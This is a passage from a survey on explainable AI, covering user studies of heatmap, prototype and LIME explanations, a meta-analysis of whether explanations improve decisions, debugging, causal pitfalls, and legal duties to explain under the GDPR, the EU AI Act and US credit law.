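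A faithful explanation can be hard to use, as BagNet's heatmaps were. BagNet always predicts the class with the strongest heatmap, so participants could have identified its prediction by choosing the reddest of four maps. They did so only 50.4% of the time when BagNet was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, probably because the maps looked too similar. The comparison with GradCAM is relevant to the source of the explanation because both methods produce heatmaps. But they explain different networks, so the source may not account for the whole difference in results.

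ProtoTree had 511 decision nodes and needed up to ten steps for a prediction. People in a pilot study found this overwhelming, so in the main task Kim and colleagues showed participants the network's earlier decisions and asked them to make only the last two. Participants understood decision trees well enough to answer 86.5% of questions about a simple one correctly. They had difficulty with the prototypes, and their ratings of how similar two image parts looked had a correlation of only 0.06 with the network's similarity scores.

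*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE separates the prototypes by class and hides the network's similarity scores, although many prototype networks use those scores to choose between classes. The objection is fair, and HIVE may underrate ProtoPNet. However, ProtoPNet's full explanation of one prediction includes ten prototypes with their source images, heatmaps, scores and weights, and showing all this could easily have confused people more.

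Kim and colleagues also asked how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before participants preferred it. The answers averaged 6.2% for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9% for high-risk ones, such as self-driving cars. They are rough estimates of the smallest accuracy gap (Rosenfeld's D) that would justify a black box. They are hard to rely on because the question was hypothetical and the participants valued explanations that had often led them to accept wrong predictions.

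### The same question in eight formats

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) compares more explanation formats than any other study here, but it provides no evidence about sources. A virtual agent helped 286 people answer multiple-choice questions about short stories, and the researchers wrote all of its explanations by hand. The decision tree and feature scores did not come from a model, so none of the explanations could be faithful or unfaithful to one.

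Each participant saw one of eight versions:

- a sentence naming the most relevant feature;
- a counterfactual;
- a decision tree with three tests;
- the probability of each answer;
- the percentage of experts who chose each answer;
- three similar cases with their answers;
- a relevance score for each feature;
- no explanation.

The agent answered 5 of the 14 main questions incorrectly, and in those cases its explanation supported the wrong answer. The format did not significantly affect how many questions people answered correctly, how long they took or how often they accepted the agent's advice. But with about 36 people per version, the study could have missed small differences.

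People did rate the formats differently on a questionnaire about how understandable and usable the explanations were. Counterfactuals had the highest average and were the only format rated significantly above no explanation, while answer probabilities came last. The ratings correlated with trust in the agent at 0.56 but with accuracy at only 0.15, so they accounted for about 2% of the variation in accuracy. A designer who chose a format by its ratings would mainly be choosing the one people trusted most.

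Rosenberger and colleagues varied the model and its plots within a single source. They had 108 people act as managers of a bicycle rental company and read additive models of demand. For one of two groups, a program learned from each person's answers which version suited them, such as one with fewer features or less detailed curves. Different people ended up with different versions, but personalization didn't significantly improve their insights or their opinion of the models. Both groups already reported that they understood the models well, which left little room for improvement.

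### Whether explanations improve decisions

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people made decisions such as classifying a text or an image. He measured the benefit as a standardized mean difference:

SMD = (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation

People given predictions and explanations did considerably better than people with no help (SMD 0.52), but most of that benefit came from the predictions. They did only slightly better than people given the predictions alone (SMD 0.09). If the scores follow bell curves, a random person with explanations would beat a random person with only the predictions about 52.5% of the time.

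Even 0.09 may be too high, because the SMD was 0.28 in the studies Haag rated as having a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those rated low-risk, where it was not statistically significant. By type of explanation, the SMD was 0.11 for feature scores, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Most of the studies used post-hoc methods, so the analysis can't establish whether readable models would do better.

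Some individual studies find much larger benefits. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) tested heatmaps on experts doing real tasks from their own fields. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate was five times lower with heatmaps than with predictions alone, though a ratio like this can reflect a small absolute difference when errors are already rare. Still, heatmaps may plausibly help experts more than laypeople, because an expert can look at the marked area and judge whether the program is right about it.

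Haag left out studies in which people had to predict the model's answer, and explanations seem to help more with that task. Participants who saw the two-feature price model could predict its answers, and those in the ExpO experiment could change a model's prediction in fewer steps. An explanation describes the model, but deciding whether the model is right also takes knowledge of the apartment, the bird or the patient. A novice can fully understand the explanation and still accept a wrong answer.

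### Debugging

When designing their apartment experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from the model's coefficients that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they invented an apartment that would expose the fault. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the same coefficients made participants less likely to notice the problem. The researchers were looking for inputs on which the model would fail, while the participants were trying to estimate a price.

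Each source helps with a different part of debugging. With a readable model, a developer can work out where it will fail before it does. A list of selected features quickly shows a field that shouldn't be there, such as a patient's record number, but not how the model uses it. When the model is unreadable and its inputs are images or text, a separate tool is often the only practical choice.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a deliberately flawed classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which the wolves always had snow behind them, so it learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Ten students said they trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and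 25 mentioned snow.

The same students answered before and after, with no comparison group, so some may have noticed the snow only because they looked twice. But the change is large, and the task suits a post-hoc tool well because anyone who suspects snow can edit it out of a photograph and run the classifier again. If the explanation is wrong, this quick test will show it.

This protection is limited, because a developer can test a suspicious explanation but will probably not test one that looks sensible. An explanation that highlights the animal does not prove that the classifier ignores the background, so a developer who finds nothing wrong in the explanations still has to test the model on unusual inputs.

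### Scientific discovery

A scientist usually cares about a model only as a way to learn about the world. An explanation that is faithful to the model can still mislead the scientist, because the model may have learned a pattern that isn't a cause. Silva and colleagues make this point about feature scores, which they say show only correlations between features and predictions.

In the running example, suppose that high blood pressure raises a patient's risk of illness by 30 percentage points and that the medication lowers it by 20. Everyone with high blood pressure in the records takes the medication, so their risk is only 10 points higher than that of other patients. A model that predicts this risk from blood pressure and smoking will learn the 10-point difference, and a faithful explanation will attribute 10 points to blood pressure. A researcher who reads this as the effect of high blood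 pressure will underestimate that effect by two-thirds.

Changing the source of the explanation doesn't help, because the coefficients of a readable model, a statistic computed from the records and a SHAP score all depend on the same patients, none of whom has untreated high blood pressure. The researcher needs records of untreated patients or reliable outside knowledge about the medication. Caruana's doctors had such knowledge about asthma, but in a new field of research there may be nobody who can recognise the mistake.

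An explanation can still be a good source of hypotheses. It may even help if the explanation assigns importance to features the model doesn't use, as SHAP with conditional sampling did in the simulated drug study.

### Legal duties to explain

A person refused a loan or a job may have a legal right to an explanation. The main duties in the European Union and the United States differ in who must explain and how much.

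| Law | Who has to explain | What they have to provide | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation responsible for the personal data | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision | 25 May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses the AI system | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026 in the original text, but see below |
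| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender | The specific main reasons for refusing credit | The 1970s |

### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet case

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to information about the logic involved in decisions that a program makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit agency's score itself counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The Court rejected the argument that the agency only calculates a score and the lender makes the decision.

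A 2025 case settled more questions about what people can ask for. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated assessment and found her credit standing insufficient. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that the contract would have cost €10 a month. The customer asked how the agency had reached its assessment.

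In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice ruled that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. Sending her the algorithm or a complicated formula would not be enough. If the agency believes the information includes a trade secret, it must give the information to an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

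The ruling doesn't mention surrogates or SHAP, but the words "actually applied" seem to require faithfulness, and "intelligible" requires explicitness. A small readable model can meet both if someone puts its rule into ordinary language. A list of features is probably not enough on its own, because it shows which data the program used but not how.

A separate tool is riskier because its explanation can lead someone to challenge a decision on grounds that the model didn't use. Suppose patient 111 in the running example has a right to an explanation of the flag. The surrogate tree gives smoking and medication as the reasons, which is easy to understand, but the model uses smoking and high blood pressure. If the patient proved that the record of medication was a mistake and had it corrected, the model would still flag them.

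A counterfactual fits the ruling better, because the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. Such a statement is easy to check and shows the person which entries are worth disputing. But a single counterfactual covers only one way to get a different result, so a company could choose one that draws attention away from a more questionable feature.

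The procedure for trade secrets could help with this problem. A court that receives the model can compare it with the explanation the customer received. The customer couldn't do that alone, and neither could a researcher who sees only the agency's published scores.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" to people who face a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include many used for hiring, credit scoring, education and public benefits. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 also covers cases where a human makes the final decision. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

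Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, so it is doubtful how much anyone can demand under the article before then.

None of the three sources is enough to satisfy Article 86, because each explains only the model. The organisation has to explain the system's role in the decision, for example whether an official rejected every applicant below a certain score or only read those applications more carefully. An organisation might try to satisfy the article with a good account of its procedure and very little about the model, and it is not yet clear how much detail about the model courts will require.

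### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders must give applicants the specific main reasons for a refusal or tell them how to request those reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, rules out vague reasons such as the lender's internal policy or a failure to reach the required score. According to its official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

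The duty is narrower than the European one. A lender can write "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant, so a short list of features is enough. But the list has to be faithful. If the lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system scored, and the lender can't leave out a main one. SHAP with conditional sampling is therefore unsuitable for writing these notices, since it can give credit to a feature the model ignores if that feature is correlated with one the model uses.

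The commentary also describes how to find the main reasons in a points system. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls:

shortfall = average points for the factor − applicant's points for the factor

For a linear model, this is the negative of the SHAP score computed with independent sampling, if both use an average over the same people. A readable points system therefore provides the reasons without a separate tool.

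The commentary accepts more than one average. The lender may use all applicants, or only those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. In this invented example, the pass mark is 90 and the applicant has 65 points:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, applicants just above the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 45 | 25 | 30 | 10 |
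| Existing debts | 35 | 40 | 5 | 50 | 15 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 12 | 2 | 12 | 2 |

The main reason is income under the first method and existing debts under the second. Both comparisons are accurate and come from the same fully readable model, and a lender could lawfully use either. The second is probably more useful to an applicant who wants to qualify next time, because it compares them with people who only just passed.
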